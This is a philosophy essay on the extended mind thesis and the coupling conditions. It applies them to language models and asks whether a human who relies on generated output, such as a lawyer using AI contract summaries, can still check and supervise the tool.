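# Extended cognition in human-AI systems: can the human member still check the results?

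## What does it mean for a person and a tool to form one thinking system?

Extended cognition is the view, in the philosophy of mind, that some of a person's thinking takes place partly in things outside the body, such as a notebook or a computer program. On this view, a person and a tool can work together so closely that they form one thinking system, called a "coupled system". The tool then does part of the thinking, much as a region of the brain does, rather than only helping the person think. Clark and Chalmers set out the standard version of the view in *The extended mind* (1998).

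Clark and Chalmers's main example was a paper notebook, which holds only what its owner has put there. A language model, an AI system that writes text on request, produces answers its user has never seen, and the person who relies on those answers is often also the person who has to catch the mistakes. These two roles may conflict, because one of Clark and Chalmers's criteria for counting a tool as part of the mind is that its user believes what it delivers without checking it. Clark's *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) now applies the idea of the extended mind to such systems, and treats building "hybrid thinking systems" as part of basic human nature. Whether the human member of such a hybrid can still check the results is a further question, and the notebook argument is the place to start.

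### The argument from equal function

Clark and Chalmers begin with the computer game Tetris, in which the player fits falling shapes into slots. The player can rotate a shape in imagination or press a button to rotate it on the screen. The psychologists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, whose figures Clark and Chalmers cite, report that a quarter turn takes about 300 milliseconds by button, including 200 to select the button, and about 1,000 in imagination. They also found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, not only to turn it for a slot they have already chosen. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that does what the button does, and they expect most people to count the implant's work as thinking. But the implant and the button perform the same operation. They differ only in that the implant is inside the skull, and whether thinking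 can extend beyond the skull is the question in dispute.

From this, Clark and Chalmers draw a general rule, which Clark later named the parity principle. A part of the world is part of a person's thinking when it does a job that we would readily call thinking if it happened in the head. Only the job matters, whatever the thing doing it is made of. The rule applies where the person and the object act on each other, and where taking the object away would lower the person's performance just as losing a piece of the brain would.

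Clark and Chalmers add a case about belief, because a sceptic could accept that a brief operation like rotating a shape can happen partly outside the head but insist that beliefs can't. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he carries a notebook everywhere, writes down what he learns and looks things up when he needs them. He hears of the same exhibition, finds the address in the notebook, and goes. We would ordinarily say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address, since most of a person's beliefs are stored in memory without being thought about. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook.

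Gertler sets out the argument in steps in *The Narrow Mind*. The entries in Otto's notebook play the same part in causing his behaviour as stored beliefs in his brain would, and stored beliefs are mental states. Anything that plays the same causal part as one of a person's mental states is itself one of that person's mental states. The entries are therefore among Otto's mental states, and the notebook is part of his mind. Gertler accepts that this conclusion follows from the premises, but rejects it.

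The most common response is that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook, and forms a belief about the street when he reads it. Clark, in *Memento's Revenge*, calls this the "Otto 2-step" and asks why nobody describes Inga the same way, as someone who believes her memory holds the address, consults her memory, and then forms a belief about the street. We don't because she uses her memory without having such thoughts about it, and after years of practice Otto uses his notebook the same way. Clark and Chalmers treat the remaining differences as shallow. Otto could have his notebook stolen and cannot read it in the dark, but Inga could also lose her memory to drink or surgery, and cannot recall much while asleep.

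In a variation on the case, Twin Otto is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards, but some time ago he wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. Clark and Chalmers say that he believes the museum is on 51st Street, and he walks there. They use this variation to show that two people can differ in belief while their brains match. It also shows how an error can affect a coupled system, because Twin Otto trusts the entry as he would trust a memory and acts on it without checking.

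### The four coupling conditions

If a notebook can hold beliefs, something has to stop every library and telephone directory from holding them as well. Clark and Chalmers therefore pick out four features of Otto's case, the coupling conditions:

1. Constant use: the notebook is "a constant in Otto's life", and where its contents would be relevant he rarely acts without consulting it.
2. Easy access: the information in it is "directly available without difficulty".
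3. Automatic endorsement: on retrieving information from the notebook, Otto "automatically endorses it".
4. Prior endorsement: Otto consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Clark and Chalmers call the first three conditions crucial but the status of prior endorsement "arguable", and this doubt becomes important once a tool produces new content. They also treat this kind of belief as a matter of degree. If someone often acts without looking in his diary, or answers "I don't know" without opening it, the case that he believes what is written there is weaker, and sometimes there may be no definite answer.

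In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark reduces the conditions to three by omitting prior endorsement, and he is more explicit about trust. Information from the resource should "not usually be subject to critical scrutiny", and the user should find it about as trustworthy as a clear memory. Clark thinks Otto's notebook meets these conditions but a book on a shelf at home does not. Philosophers also call the conditions "glue and trust", a label that Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, takes from Clark.

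These conditions all describe the person's relation to the tool, and none requires the tool to be accurate. Gertler illustrates this with Elsa, whose occurrent beliefs (the ones before her mind at a given moment) come from an evil demon. The demon is always present, and Elsa easily receives what he sends and cannot help believing it. Gertler also supposes that Elsa once thought the demon virtuous and willingly handed her thoughts over to him, which serves as a kind of prior endorsement. On Gertler's reading, the demon then meets all four conditions, however untrustworthy he is. She offers this as a reason to doubt that the conditions mark out a mind. But even someone who keeps the conditions has to accept that a tool can be as tightly coupled to its user as Otto's notebook and still be mostly wrong.

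### Three claims to keep apart

Three claims of different strength are easy to confuse. The weakest is that a tool helps thinking, which is also true of coffee and a quiet room. A stronger claim is that the tool is part of the thinking process, as the Tetris button is supposed to be, or the letter tiles that a Scrabble player rearranges to find a word. The strongest is that the tool's contents are the person's own beliefs, which is the claim about Otto.

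Clark and Chalmers themselves acknowledge the step between the last two. They admit that a reader could accept everything they say about processing and still hold that beliefs, desires and experiences all depend on the brain alone. They argue only that some mental states, chiefly beliefs, can depend partly on things outside the brain, and they allow that experiences may be internal. They use the coupling conditions at this later stage to help judge when a person already believes what an object contains.

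Gertler resists the strongest claim. She agrees that Otto's notebook is on a par with stored memory, but concludes that neither is strictly part of the mind, because only occurrent states are, such as a thought someone is having now. On her view, Inga's knowledge of the address, before she thinks of it, is no more part of her mind than Otto's notebook is part of his.

The distinction is useful in practice when the tool is a language model. A programmer who trades drafts with a model for an afternoon, each version prompting the next, can reasonably argue that the model took part in the thinking. It would be much odder to say that the programmer already believed whatever the model was going to write. The process claim may therefore hold in many cases where the belief claim fails, and a person can act on a wrong answer whether or not the belief claim holds.

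### Does being connected to a mind make a thing part of it?

The best-known objection is that meeting the coupling conditions could never make a tool part of a person's mind. Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to the mathematician. They accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is to infer that an object is part of a thinker's mind because it interacts closely with the thinker. Nerve cells, for example, act on muscles without being parts of them. In a 2010 blog post, *"Defending the Bounds of Cognition" Revisited 2*, Aizawa recalls an older example, the metal strip in a thermostat. The strip's expansion is causally tied to the heater and the air in the room, but it happens only in the strip.

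On their account, whether something is part of a mind depends on the kind of process that goes on in it, so we need a "mark of the cognitive", a theory of what distinguishes thinking from other processes. They propose that thinking involves symbols with meaning of their own. A stop sign and the ink in a notebook mean what they do because people have agreed that they should, but a thought about a tree needs no such agreement. They add that brains process information by different principles from notebooks and consumer electronics. They claim only that thinking does not currently extend beyond the brain, not that it never could.

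Clark replies in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, where he attributes much of the dispute to "crossed wires". He never meant that coupling turns a pencil into a thing that thinks. In a passage that Piredda quotes, he doubts that it makes sense to call any object, even a single neuron, cognitive or noncognitive by itself. On his account, coupling makes the object a proper part of a larger system, and that system thinks. Piredda goes further and says that the alleged fallacy is simply the thesis. Once we stop assuming that a mind ends at the skin, we need another way to find its limits, and extended-mind theorists propose tracing which things affect one another. Adams and Aizawa require a thinking process to have meaning of its own, but they concede that it is unclear how much of the process must have it. Otto's brain supplies plenty, so Piredda sees nothing in their requirement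 that excludes the notebook.

Aizawa replied in *Notes on Clark's Review 4* (2010) that coupling may settle what belongs to a person's cognitive system, but not what happens in each part of it. For example, a monitor is part of a computer system, but that doesn't settle whether the monitor computes. This seems right. If Otto's notebook may be part of his cognitive system, the remaining question is whether any thinking happens on the paper.

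Philosophers remain divided. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report a survey from autumn 2020 in which 51.3 per cent of those who answered the question accepted or leaned towards the extended mind and 37.1 per cent went against it. Only about 950 people answered, many of them volunteers for the optional part of the questionnaire, so the figures are a rough guide. (Chalmers is the co-author of the 1998 article, where a footnote lists the authors "in order of degree of belief in the central thesis". Clark comes first.)

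### What the dispute leaves open: checking and supervising

We can ask whether a person is able to check a tool's results without first settling whether the tool is part of the person's mind. When Adams and Aizawa describe the fallacy, they allow that a person may always have a notebook at hand, use it a lot and "trust it implicitly". They deny only that this makes the notebook part of the person's memory. Both sides accept that people can rely on a tool without scrutiny. On Clark and Chalmers's view, Twin Otto had a false belief stored on paper, while on Adams and Aizawa's view, he had a habit of believing what he read, and this time the page was wrong. He ends up on 51st Street either way, and the same things might have stopped him.

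Whether a person and a tool form one thinking system does matter for other questions. Clark and Chalmers suggest that tampering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as tampering with the person. The answer also bears on whether a tool can count as part of the mind if its user keeps checking it, which is a separate question from whether the user will catch a mistake.

Two words need fixed meanings before that problem can be discussed. Checking means testing a particular output against something other than the tool's own word. Otto checks the address if he telephones the museum or looks at a street map. Reading the entry a second time is no check, and neither is asking a language model whether it is sure. Supervising is broader: it means knowing how reliable the tool is at present, noticing when its results go wrong, and being able to correct or stop it. A person's control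 over a tool can accordingly be examined at three levels:

- testing one output;
- knowing the tool's present reliability;
- being able to correct or stop the tool.

Success at one level does not guarantee success at the others. Otto may confirm the museum's address and learn very little about the rest of the notebook. If one entry in ten is wrong and he checks ten entries picked at random, he will find no errors about a third of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). He could also know that a tenth of his entries are wrong but have no idea whether the one he is using today is among them.

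The word "present" is there because a good record can go out of date. Gertler imagines that someone secretly swaps Otto's notebook for a copy that is identical except that it puts the museum on 51st Street, then returns the original about an hour later. She uses the story to ask how Otto knows his own beliefs, but it applies equally to supervision. During that hour, everything Otto has learned about his notebook is about one he no longer has. The user of an online AI system can be in a similar position whenever the company that runs it replaces the model without changing the interface.

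Whether a person can correct or stop a tool depends on what they can still do without it. Otto can cross out a bad entry once he has found it, but giving up the notebook would be harder because he began carrying it when his memory failed. If Inga kept a notebook for convenience, she could close it and rely on her memory.

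## Do the coupling conditions fit a tool that produces new answers?

Otto wrote every line of his notebook himself. A language model is a generative tool, meaning one that produces content its user has never seen or accepted. Suppose an AI assistant summarises 1,000 contracts a month for a lawyer, who advises her clients from the summaries and reads few of the originals. She relies on the assistant about as heavily as Otto relies on his notebook. Of the four coupling conditions, the assistant can meet constant use and easy access, and it meets automatic endorsement if she takes the summaries on trust. It can't meet prior endorsement, because she hasn't already seen and accepted what each new summary says.

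### Constant use and easy access

In 1998 Clark and Chalmers thought the Internet was "likely to fail on multiple counts" as part of a person's mind, unless that person was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. Many more people now come close to that description. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 31 per cent of adults reported interacting with AI several times a day.

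Constant use means rarely acting without the tool where it would be relevant, which is a slightly stricter standard than frequent use. But the lawyer only has to meet it for contracts, so it doesn't matter that the lawyer never asks the assistant about anything else. Clark and Chalmers allow that another person may hold some of our beliefs within a single domain, such as a waiter at a favourite restaurant who knows which meals a customer likes.

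Easy access to a chatbot does not help anyone see how it works. *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* (Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways in which the chatbots of 2023 were easy to use. After some practice, the user stops noticing the interface and attends only to the task, as a carpenter does with a hammer. This is called transparency in use. The user also understands the output easily because it is in ordinary language. But the companies did not disclose exactly what text they had trained the chatbots on, and nobody could explain why a particular question got a particular answer. Chatbots that search the web can now point to some of their sources, which helps more with the lack of disclosure than with explaining the answers.

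The word "access" covers two different cases, however. Otto's notebook contains the museum's address before he opens it, and will contain the same address tomorrow. A model's answer usually doesn't exist until someone asks for it, and may change from one occasion to the next. Heersmink and his co-authors asked ChatGPT when Leonardo painted the Mona Lisa, and got the answers 1802 and 1815 in March 2023, then 1502 in July. Leonardo died in 1519, so the first two answers must be wrong. If we said that the user already had a belief about the date before asking, it would be hard to say which date they believed.

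Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto's information counts as a belief partly because it is reliably there when he needs it. With a chatbot, only the ability to produce some answer is reliably there. The contract assistant is a mixed case because the text of its summary stays the same once the firm has filed it. The file is then like Otto's notebook, except that the assistant wrote it.

### Automatic endorsement and prior endorsement

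The assistant meets the automatic endorsement condition if the lawyer advises her client from its summary without checking the contract, but not if she compares the two each time. Heersmink and colleagues give several reasons to expect that users won't check: chatbots are fluent and sound confident, their answers look like a person's testimony, and most of the answers are right.

They also argue that a user who doesn't already know the subject cannot detect a false answer from the answer alone. When they asked ChatGPT for an essay on the extended mind, it listed a 2018 article by "B. Hutchinson" that does not exist. They recognised the fabrication because they work in the field. The lawyer is less able to spot a false answer because her expertise is in contracts generally. She may know what notice period is normal, but she can't work out from that what the period is in a contract she hasn't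 read.

The comparison with Otto fails on the condition of prior endorsement. When Otto wrote down the museum's address, he had heard it from someone or read it somewhere, and he accepted it. His later trust in the notebook rests on that acceptance. Accepting an address is weaker than checking it, since Otto may have believed a careless friend, and Twin Otto wrote down the wrong street. But prior endorsement does guarantee that Otto once judged each entry for himself and that he got it from somewhere other than the notebook.

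A lawyer who wrote her own summaries would be in Otto's position, since she would have read each contract when she summarized it. With generated summaries, she hasn't read the contracts and can't easily do so afterwards. If a contract takes 20 minutes to read properly, 1,000 contracts a month would take about 333 hours, or roughly two months of full-time work. The assistant is useful because it saves her that reading, but the reading would also have given her a basis for trusting the summaries.

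### How firmly did Clark and Chalmers require prior endorsement?

Clark and Chalmers don't hold the prior endorsement condition very firmly. They call its status "arguable" because people may acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering, without consciously accepting them. In a footnote, they add that the condition makes a person's history part of what it is to believe something, and they describe two responses without choosing between them. One is to remove history altogether, which drops prior endorsement and makes constant use a matter of what the person is now disposed to do. The other is to let history count for something, as long as present facts count for more.

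Later writers have mostly worked without the condition. Clark's shorter list omits it, and *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability* (Oliveira, 2025) treats the remaining three as the established conditions.

The case for dropping the requirement of conscious approval seems good to us for biological memory. Inga must have picked up many beliefs that she never consciously approved, and it would be unfair to ask more of Otto's notebook than of her brain. Dropping the requirement also makes little practical difference for the notebook, because Otto writes the entries himself either way.

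Dropping the prior endorsement condition makes a large difference for a generative tool, because it was the only one of the four conditions that required the user to have considered and accepted the content. Without that condition, a summary can meet the other three even if nobody has ever compared it with the contract and the lawyer has never thought about its content before acting on it.

Clark and Chalmers come close to allowing this in their 1998 article, even with all their conditions in place. They say that a person's beliefs might be embodied in a secretary, an accountant or a collaborator, and that what matters is a high degree of trust, reliance and accessibility. They don't mention prior endorsement there. An accountant works out figures that the client has never seen, so if a client's belief about his tax bill can be in the accountant's files, it is hard to see why the lawyer's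 belief about a contract couldn't be in a generated summary. One difference is that an accountant can vouch for the figures. Heersmink and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod, point out that experts can usually vouch for an instrument too, but that no expert could give a general assurance about what the chatbots of 2023 produced.

Dropping the prior-endorsement condition also creates a problem for the theory. *Extended cognition and the explosion of knowledge* (2014) argues that, on accounts like Clark and Chalmers's, people who routinely use the Internet on their phones have millions of stored beliefs, including the birth dates of Moroccan politicians and the coordinates of villages in southern Indonesia. It also criticizes the criteria philosophers have proposed to avoid this result. Requiring prior endorsement would avoid it, since hardly anyone has ever accepted those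 birth dates, but would also rule out beliefs that Inga acquired without noticing. Generative tools make the excess of beliefs worse because they can produce answers to almost any question, including ones nobody has asked before.

We think this counts against the strong claim that a tool's contents are the user's own beliefs, at least for summaries the lawyer hasn't opened. It would be strange to say on Monday that she believes a contract runs for five years because of a file she won't open until Thursday. The weaker claim, that the assistant takes part in her thinking, is more plausible, because the assistant does reading she would otherwise do herself and her advice depends on the result.

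### Is a well-used model only consulted?

Margondai and colleagues reject the classical account for language models. Otto trusts his notebook without checking it, but they argue that a sensible user should not accept a model's output automatically, because models are poor at indicating when they are wrong. They cite a 2024 study in which models mostly gave confidence levels between 80 and 100 per cent, whether or not they were right. A model that someone uses well is "consulted, not extended", because it fails the condition of automatic endorsement.

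The figures come from older models, and newer ones may be better calibrated. But whatever the exact figures, automatic acceptance is risky as long as some wrong answers look like right ones.

The argument's conclusion applies only to a model that someone uses well. If the lawyer never opens a contract, the argument doesn't rule out that the assistant is part of her mind, but if she becomes more careful, the assistant stops being part of it. These results are consistent because the coupling conditions don't measure how well a tool serves its user, so we shouldn't treat meeting them as an achievement. The argument also assumes that automatic endorsement is necessary, which some philosophers deny.

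Margondai and colleagues prefer the term "AI extenders", which José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold proposed in 2019. On Margondai and colleagues' account, a system can extend someone's abilities even if the person does not accept its output automatically, so the careful lawyer and the careless one can both have an extender. The term also draws attention to how an AI system differs from a notebook or a calculator. An AI system adapts to its user and can do much more, which brings particular risks: the user's own ability may weaken, the user may become dependent, and someone may manipulate the user through the system.

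"Extender" seems the more useful description of the contract assistant. It lets us ask what the lawyer can still do without first deciding whether she trusts the assistant too much for it to count as a tool or too little for it to count as part of her. But the term no longer settles anything about where her mind ends. A philosopher who cared about that question would reasonably complain that Margondai and colleagues have replaced it with a different one. They more or less agree, since they say that the practically important question is empirical.

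### Models that look things up

Clark himself has written about language models and the extended mind, but on a different question from the lawyer's. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) ask whether a model can itself be an extended system, with a database in the role of Otto's notebook. They built a chatbot called Digital Andy, which answers questions about Clark's philosophy. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a database for passages relevant to the user's question and sends them to the model along with the question. The database contained 58 of Clark's publications, cut into short passages.

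Smart and colleagues found two problems with the parallel with Otto. First, the model seemed to have already learned much of Clark's work. When they switched off the database and told the model to impersonate Clark, it still answered some of the test questions well. They reply that Inga could also keep a notebook, and consulting it would still be extended thinking even though she could have remembered the address. What matters is whether the model uses the retrieved text, and its answers suggested that it did.

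The other, more serious problem was that Otto decides to open his notebook, but in Digital Andy a separate program does the searching and the model receives whatever it finds. They conclude that Digital Andy probably isn't an extended system, though they note in a footnote that the three of them disagree about how much this matters. Models that decide for themselves when to search avoid this problem.

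None of this shows that a model extends its user's mind, and Smart and colleagues do not claim that it does. Their test can still be applied to the lawyer, but the result depends on what starts the process. If she asks the assistant about a particular contract, she starts it herself, as Otto does. If the firm's software summarises every incoming contract and sends the summary to her inbox, she is closer to Digital Andy, because she receives material that something else has selected for her.

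In the same experiment, Digital Andy was asked about Clark's cat, Lolo. It gave a good answer when it searched the database paragraph by paragraph. When it searched by longer sections, it found no passage that mentioned the cat, and its answer missed that Clark had one. Smart and colleagues could trace the failure because their software lists the passages it retrieves. A similar list would let the lawyer check what a summary includes against the clauses behind it. It would help much less with a clause that the search had missed, since that clause wouldn't be on the list.

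### Content that arrives midway through a thought

So far the assistant has delivered finished summaries. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, focus more on tools that contribute while a person is still making something. Their opening example is a conversation between two colleagues. One is explaining that the French philosopher Deleuze is inspiring but that his writing is "too...", and she can't find the word. The other offers "abstruse", and she uses it to finish her sentence. She already held the opinion, and she adopts the word as her own.

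They call this "midtention", a term for what lies between intention, which comes from within the person, and extension into outside things. It occurs when a generative system contributes to something a person is intentionally making, its contributions become part of that process, and the person still feels to some extent like the author. A programmer accepting suggested code line by line is a likely case. They class typing a request and receiving a complete result as conversation. By their definition the contract summaries are conversation, but the lawyer might well be engaged in midtention later, when she drafts a clause and the software keeps proposing the next few words.

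The person has to adopt each suggestion for it to count. Adoption can partly replace the prior endorsement in Otto's case, since the user at least considers the content before it goes in. But Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo say that people may adopt a suggestion because it is close to what they would have written, or out of trust, laziness or a fear that their own standards are lower than the system's. For example, a lawyer might accept a proposed liability clause because it sounds professional, without checking it.

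The usual coupling conditions also fit tools that produce new answers badly, because they assume that the tool originates nothing. When that is true, as with a hammer, smooth use is a good sign that the tool is following its user's intentions. Pérez-Verdugo's counterexample is a smart tennis racket that adjusts the player's movements during a stroke. Playing with it may feel perfectly smooth even though the racket is shaping part of the shot, so the feeling of fluency doesn't show how much of the result came from the player. The same is true when writing a draft with an AI feels effortless.

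### Who else can change the tool?

Sterelny (2004), in *Externalism, epistemic artefacts and the extended mind*, denies that it helps to think of the tools we use to store and handle information as parts of our minds. In a passage quoted in a blog post, *sterelny as fan of ec* (2010), he argues that a mind interacts with a filofax very differently from how it interacts with its own memory, and that Clark underplays how often people share such tools. He calls many of our most important ones "common-use tools, not parts of coupled systems".

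If other people can reach a tool, they can also alter it, by accident or on purpose, so a person who depends on it has reason to stay on guard in a way that nobody needs to with their own memory. The risk of interference is mild for Otto's notebook, because he carries it with him and would probably notice a stranger's handwriting. It is extreme for the contract assistant, because its maker can change it without telling the lawyer, and the change may affect every summary from then on.

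Clark and Chalmers have a reply of sorts: a surgeon could alter Inga's memory too, and she still has beliefs. That seems right as far as it goes, but software companies routinely alter their products, and memory-altering surgery is not routine. In the small example of the Mona Lisa answers, Heersmink and colleagues guess that the correct date appeared because of user feedback, so strangers had apparently improved what the chatbot told everyone else. An update could as easily make some answers worse.

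Even a small change in the model can be hard for the lawyer to notice. Suppose she picks 20 contracts a month at random, reads them against their summaries, and catches every mistake in those she reads. Halfway through the month, the company replaces the model with one that leaves out an important clause in 5 per cent of its summaries. The new model then produces about 500 summaries that month, about 25 of them faulty, but only about ten of her 20 comparisons test it. There is about a 60 per cent chance that none of those ten contains a faulty summary (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). Her good experience from before the change doesn't help her, as with Otto's swapped notebook.

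Oliveira adds a condition called maintainability, which requires the human to keep evaluating whether the tool still meets the other conditions and to drop it if it doesn't. Without this condition, he argues, we would judge a tool only when we adopted it and ignore its later reliability. He also wants an off switch in place before anyone couples with an AI system, and advises against such coupling until we understand AI better.

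In the terms used here, maintainability mostly requires supervising. The lawyer has to know how reliable the assistant is now, and after an unannounced change she no longer does. Oliveira asks how we would know that an AI system is still trustworthy, but he doesn't offer a procedure, and the example suggests that a modest amount of sampling may not be enough. An off switch is easier to provide than to use, because although the lawyer can cancel the assistant in a minute, she will then have 333 hours of reading to do each month.

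Maintainability is also in some tension with automatic endorsement, because no tool could satisfy both if constant evaluation meant testing every output. The two are compatible if the lawyer evaluates the assistant from time to time and takes most individual summaries on trust. Oliveira probably has this in mind, since he speaks of evaluating the component and the coupled system. Otto might fail the maintainability condition, since nothing in Clark and Chalmers's story suggests that he ever tests his notebook.

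## Must a tool go unchecked to count as part of the mind?

*What "Extended Me" Knows* (Clark, 2015) raises a problem for combining evaluation with automatic endorsement, as a lawyer seems to do well enough by comparing a few summaries with their contracts and trusting the rest. The more carefully people vet a tool, the less it looks like part of their minds. But if they never vet it, it is hard to see how relying on it could give them knowledge. Clark presents this as a difficulty for his own side, since he assumes that minds can extend into tools and asks what a person with such a mind could know.

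### Temp and the broken thermometer

The problem starts from a disagreement about knowledge. Reliabilists hold that a person knows something when the belief is true and comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Duncan Pritchard, a philosopher whom Clark quotes at length, describes a case suggesting that this isn't enough. Temp judges the temperature of a room by reading a thermometer. The thermometer is broken, but a hidden helper keeps adjusting the room's temperature to match the reading. Temp's beliefs are reliably true, yet Pritchard concludes that he doesn't know the temperature.

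Palermos (2011), in *Belief-Forming Processes, Extended*, explains that Temp's case goes wrong because the facts respond to his beliefs rather than the other way round, since the helper changes the room to fit the reading. The usual remedy is to require that people reach the truth through some ability of their own. Palermos quotes John Greco, who says that a person who knows something got it right through "his own abilities, efforts and actions" rather than through luck.

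Clark compares Temp, whose record depends on a helper, to a darts player who keeps hitting the bull's-eye. We would stop admiring her aim if we learned that the dart steered itself. He adds that the difference matters in practice because Temp's record would collapse if the helper fell ill, and nobody who relied on Temp would expect it.

Pritchard considers two versions of the requirement. In the strong version, the credit for a true belief must go primarily to the person's ability. In the weak version, the person only needs a significant share of the credit. He prefers the weak version because of cases like that of Jenny, who gets off a train in an unfamiliar city, asks the first person she meets for directions, and gets good ones. Most of the credit goes to her informant, but if we denied that Jenny knew the way, we would also have to deny much of the knowledge people get from each other.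 Pritchard assumes that Jenny wouldn't ask an obvious tourist or believe something plainly false.

Clark adds a variation in which Temp could meet the weak requirement too. The helper takes every Wednesday off. Temp notices that projects that depend on his temperature readings tend to fail on Wednesdays, so he stops trusting the thermometer on that day. He still knows nothing about the helper, but he now deserves some credit for being right because he avoids the thermometer when it would mislead him.

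### The dilemma

Pritchard thought the weak requirement fitted Otto and his notebook well. In his retelling, Otto realises that his memory is fading and deliberately adopts the notebook to compensate, which Pritchard counts as a sign of intellectual virtue. Clark replies that he and Chalmers left this detail out on purpose. Inga just remembers things, without ever having chosen her memory as a method or formed a view of its reliability. If Otto has to think about his notebook in ways that Inga never thinks about her memory, the notebook seems to serve a different function from her memory.

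We can set out the resulting argument, the extended knowledge dilemma, in four steps:

1. Either Otto consciously treats the notebook as something to vet, or he does not.
2. If he does, the notebook is not working for him as memory works for Inga, so at that moment it looks like outside equipment.
3. If he does not, his being right owes too little to his own ability, so the notebook cannot give him knowledge.
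4. Therefore the notebook can be part of Otto's mind or a source of knowledge for him, but not both at once.

The argument is valid and nobody can reject its first premise, so a reply has to show either that the notebook remains part of Otto's mind when he vets it or that he can gain knowledge from it without vetting it. Clark doesn't want to accept the conclusion because he finds it odd that a tool could hold someone's beliefs but could not, even potentially, hold their knowledge.

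The words "at that moment" matter because Clark accepts that a real Otto would probably go through an early stage of thinking about the notebook and learning to trust it. The notebook would stay outside his mind only if he never got past that stage.

The dilemma is about knowledge, not accuracy. Temp is always right about the temperature, but the reason for denying that he knows it is that his accuracy depends on something that could fail without his noticing. The lawyer's client should care about that risk, though the client may not care whether the lawyer strictly knows the notice period in a contract as long as she gets it right.

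### Replies that leave the tool unexamined

The quickest reply is to return to plain reliabilism. If the notebook is reliable, Otto's true beliefs from it are knowledge, whether or not he has thought about its reliability. Clark mentions an example from Fred Adams that makes this attractive. People with replacement lenses for cataracts trust what they see, perhaps from the first moment, and need not know why the lenses are reliable. We would still say that they know what is in front of them.

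But plain reliabilism also implies that Temp knows the temperature, which led philosophers to look for a better theory. It doesn't help with supervision either, because a reliable tool can become unreliable, and plain reliabilism doesn't require the user to be able to notice.

Pritchard saw that his requirement could be too strict, since a child can know things by sight without any idea why eyesight is reliable. At first he exempted only faculties that people have from birth, so someone who acquired a new device would have to form a view of its reliability before it could provide knowledge. Clark disagreed because he thought a device could be so well designed that people would know things through it as soon as they had it. Pritchard then relaxed the requirement for new devices too, allowing even an unexamined device to count if the person "would respond to discrepancies were they to occur".

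Otto can meet this condition without testing a single entry, because it concerns what he would do. If he walked to 53rd Street and found a car park, he would stop believing the address. We think this large concession to Clark is reasonable. But knowledge must require more than this condition. Temp would presumably respond to a discrepancy too, for example if the thermometer read 25 degrees while he was shivering, but the helper makes sure that this never happens. Pritchard allows for this, since he presents his weak requirement as necessary for knowledge but not sufficient.

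Palermos developed the idea further in a later paper that Clark discusses. A person's faculties are connected, so a wrong output may clash with something else the person perceives, remembers or expects. Through this background monitoring, the person notices the clash without having looked for a mistake. As long as nothing clashes, people can go on trusting the tool, even if they can't say why it is reliable. They only need to be able to notice that it is unreliable in certain circumstances.

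Clark thinks even this asks for too much conscious involvement. We don't find his objection convincing, because Inga can also become aware that her memory is unreliable, for instance if she keeps arriving for appointments on the wrong day, yet it remains part of her mind. The case for treating the notebook as outside equipment rests on a comparison with Inga, so it can't depend on Otto doing something that Inga can do too. Clark himself describes a person whose calculator shows a number far from her rough estimate, and who wonders whether the device is faulty or she mistyped. She may have been using the calculator without a thought until then.

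A more serious limitation is that people notice an error this way only when it conflicts with something they know or encounter. Otto finds out that an address is wrong when he gets there, but the lawyer may know nothing that conflicts with a wrong notice period. Experiments are needed to measure how often people notice generated errors this way.

### Monitoring below awareness

Clark's own answer is that the monitoring can happen without awareness. He relies on predictive processing, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts sensory input and corrects itself when the predictions fail. According to the theory, the brain also estimates how reliable each source of information is under current conditions and weights it accordingly. For example, it learns to rely less on sight in fog.

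Clark then imagines Temp2, whose helper also has Wednesdays off. She sees the day of the week on her computer screen every morning. Over time, her brain learns to associate the word "Wednesday" with bad information from the thermometer, and on Wednesdays she does not register what it shows, even when she looks straight at it. She never realises that she distrusts it. If the helper's day off moved to Tuesday, her brain would slowly adjust.

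Clark suggests that Otto's brain can treat the notebook the same way, giving its entries a high weight as it does with some of his memories. Otto is then sensitive to the notebook's reliability without ever checking it, so the notebook can be part of his mind and also give him knowledge. Clark calls this a sophisticated kind of reliabilism, in which the brain assesses its own sources of information.

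Temp2 is better off than the original Temp, since she ignores the thermometer when it is wrong. But she couldn't warn a colleague not to use it on a Wednesday and wouldn't think to have it repaired, because she doesn't know anything is wrong with it. She has some protection against errors but isn't supervising the thermometer. Her protection also depends on a regular cue and repeated bad results. The wrong address in Twin Otto's notebook looks like every other entry, so nothing would lead his brain to give it less weight before he sets off.

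Facchin, in *Phenomenal transparency, Cognitive extension, and Predictive processing*, points out a problem with Clark's proposal. In predictive processing, the brain directs attention to a source by giving it more weight. So if Otto's brain recruits his notebook because it expects the notebook to provide high-quality information, Otto should be paying attention to the notebook. Yet many defenders of the extended mind, often including Clark, have said that a tool that is part of the mind goes unnoticed in use. Facchin proposes dropping the requirement that it go unnoticed.

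Naeem (2020), in *Is a subpersonal epistemology possible?*, rejects Clark's proposal altogether. A subpersonal process happens in some part of a person, such as the brain, but isn't something the person does. Naeem understands knowledge as a success that people have in some sense earned, and she doesn't think they can earn it through mechanisms they can't consciously access. If evidence turns up that a tool is faulty, a mechanism in the brain may become sensitive to it, but this doesn't enable the person to use the tool responsibly.

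She adds that, on Clark's account, the brain weighs information at every level, including levels that deal with things like the wavelength of light rather than beliefs. It is therefore hard to see how the weighing alone could turn a belief into knowledge.

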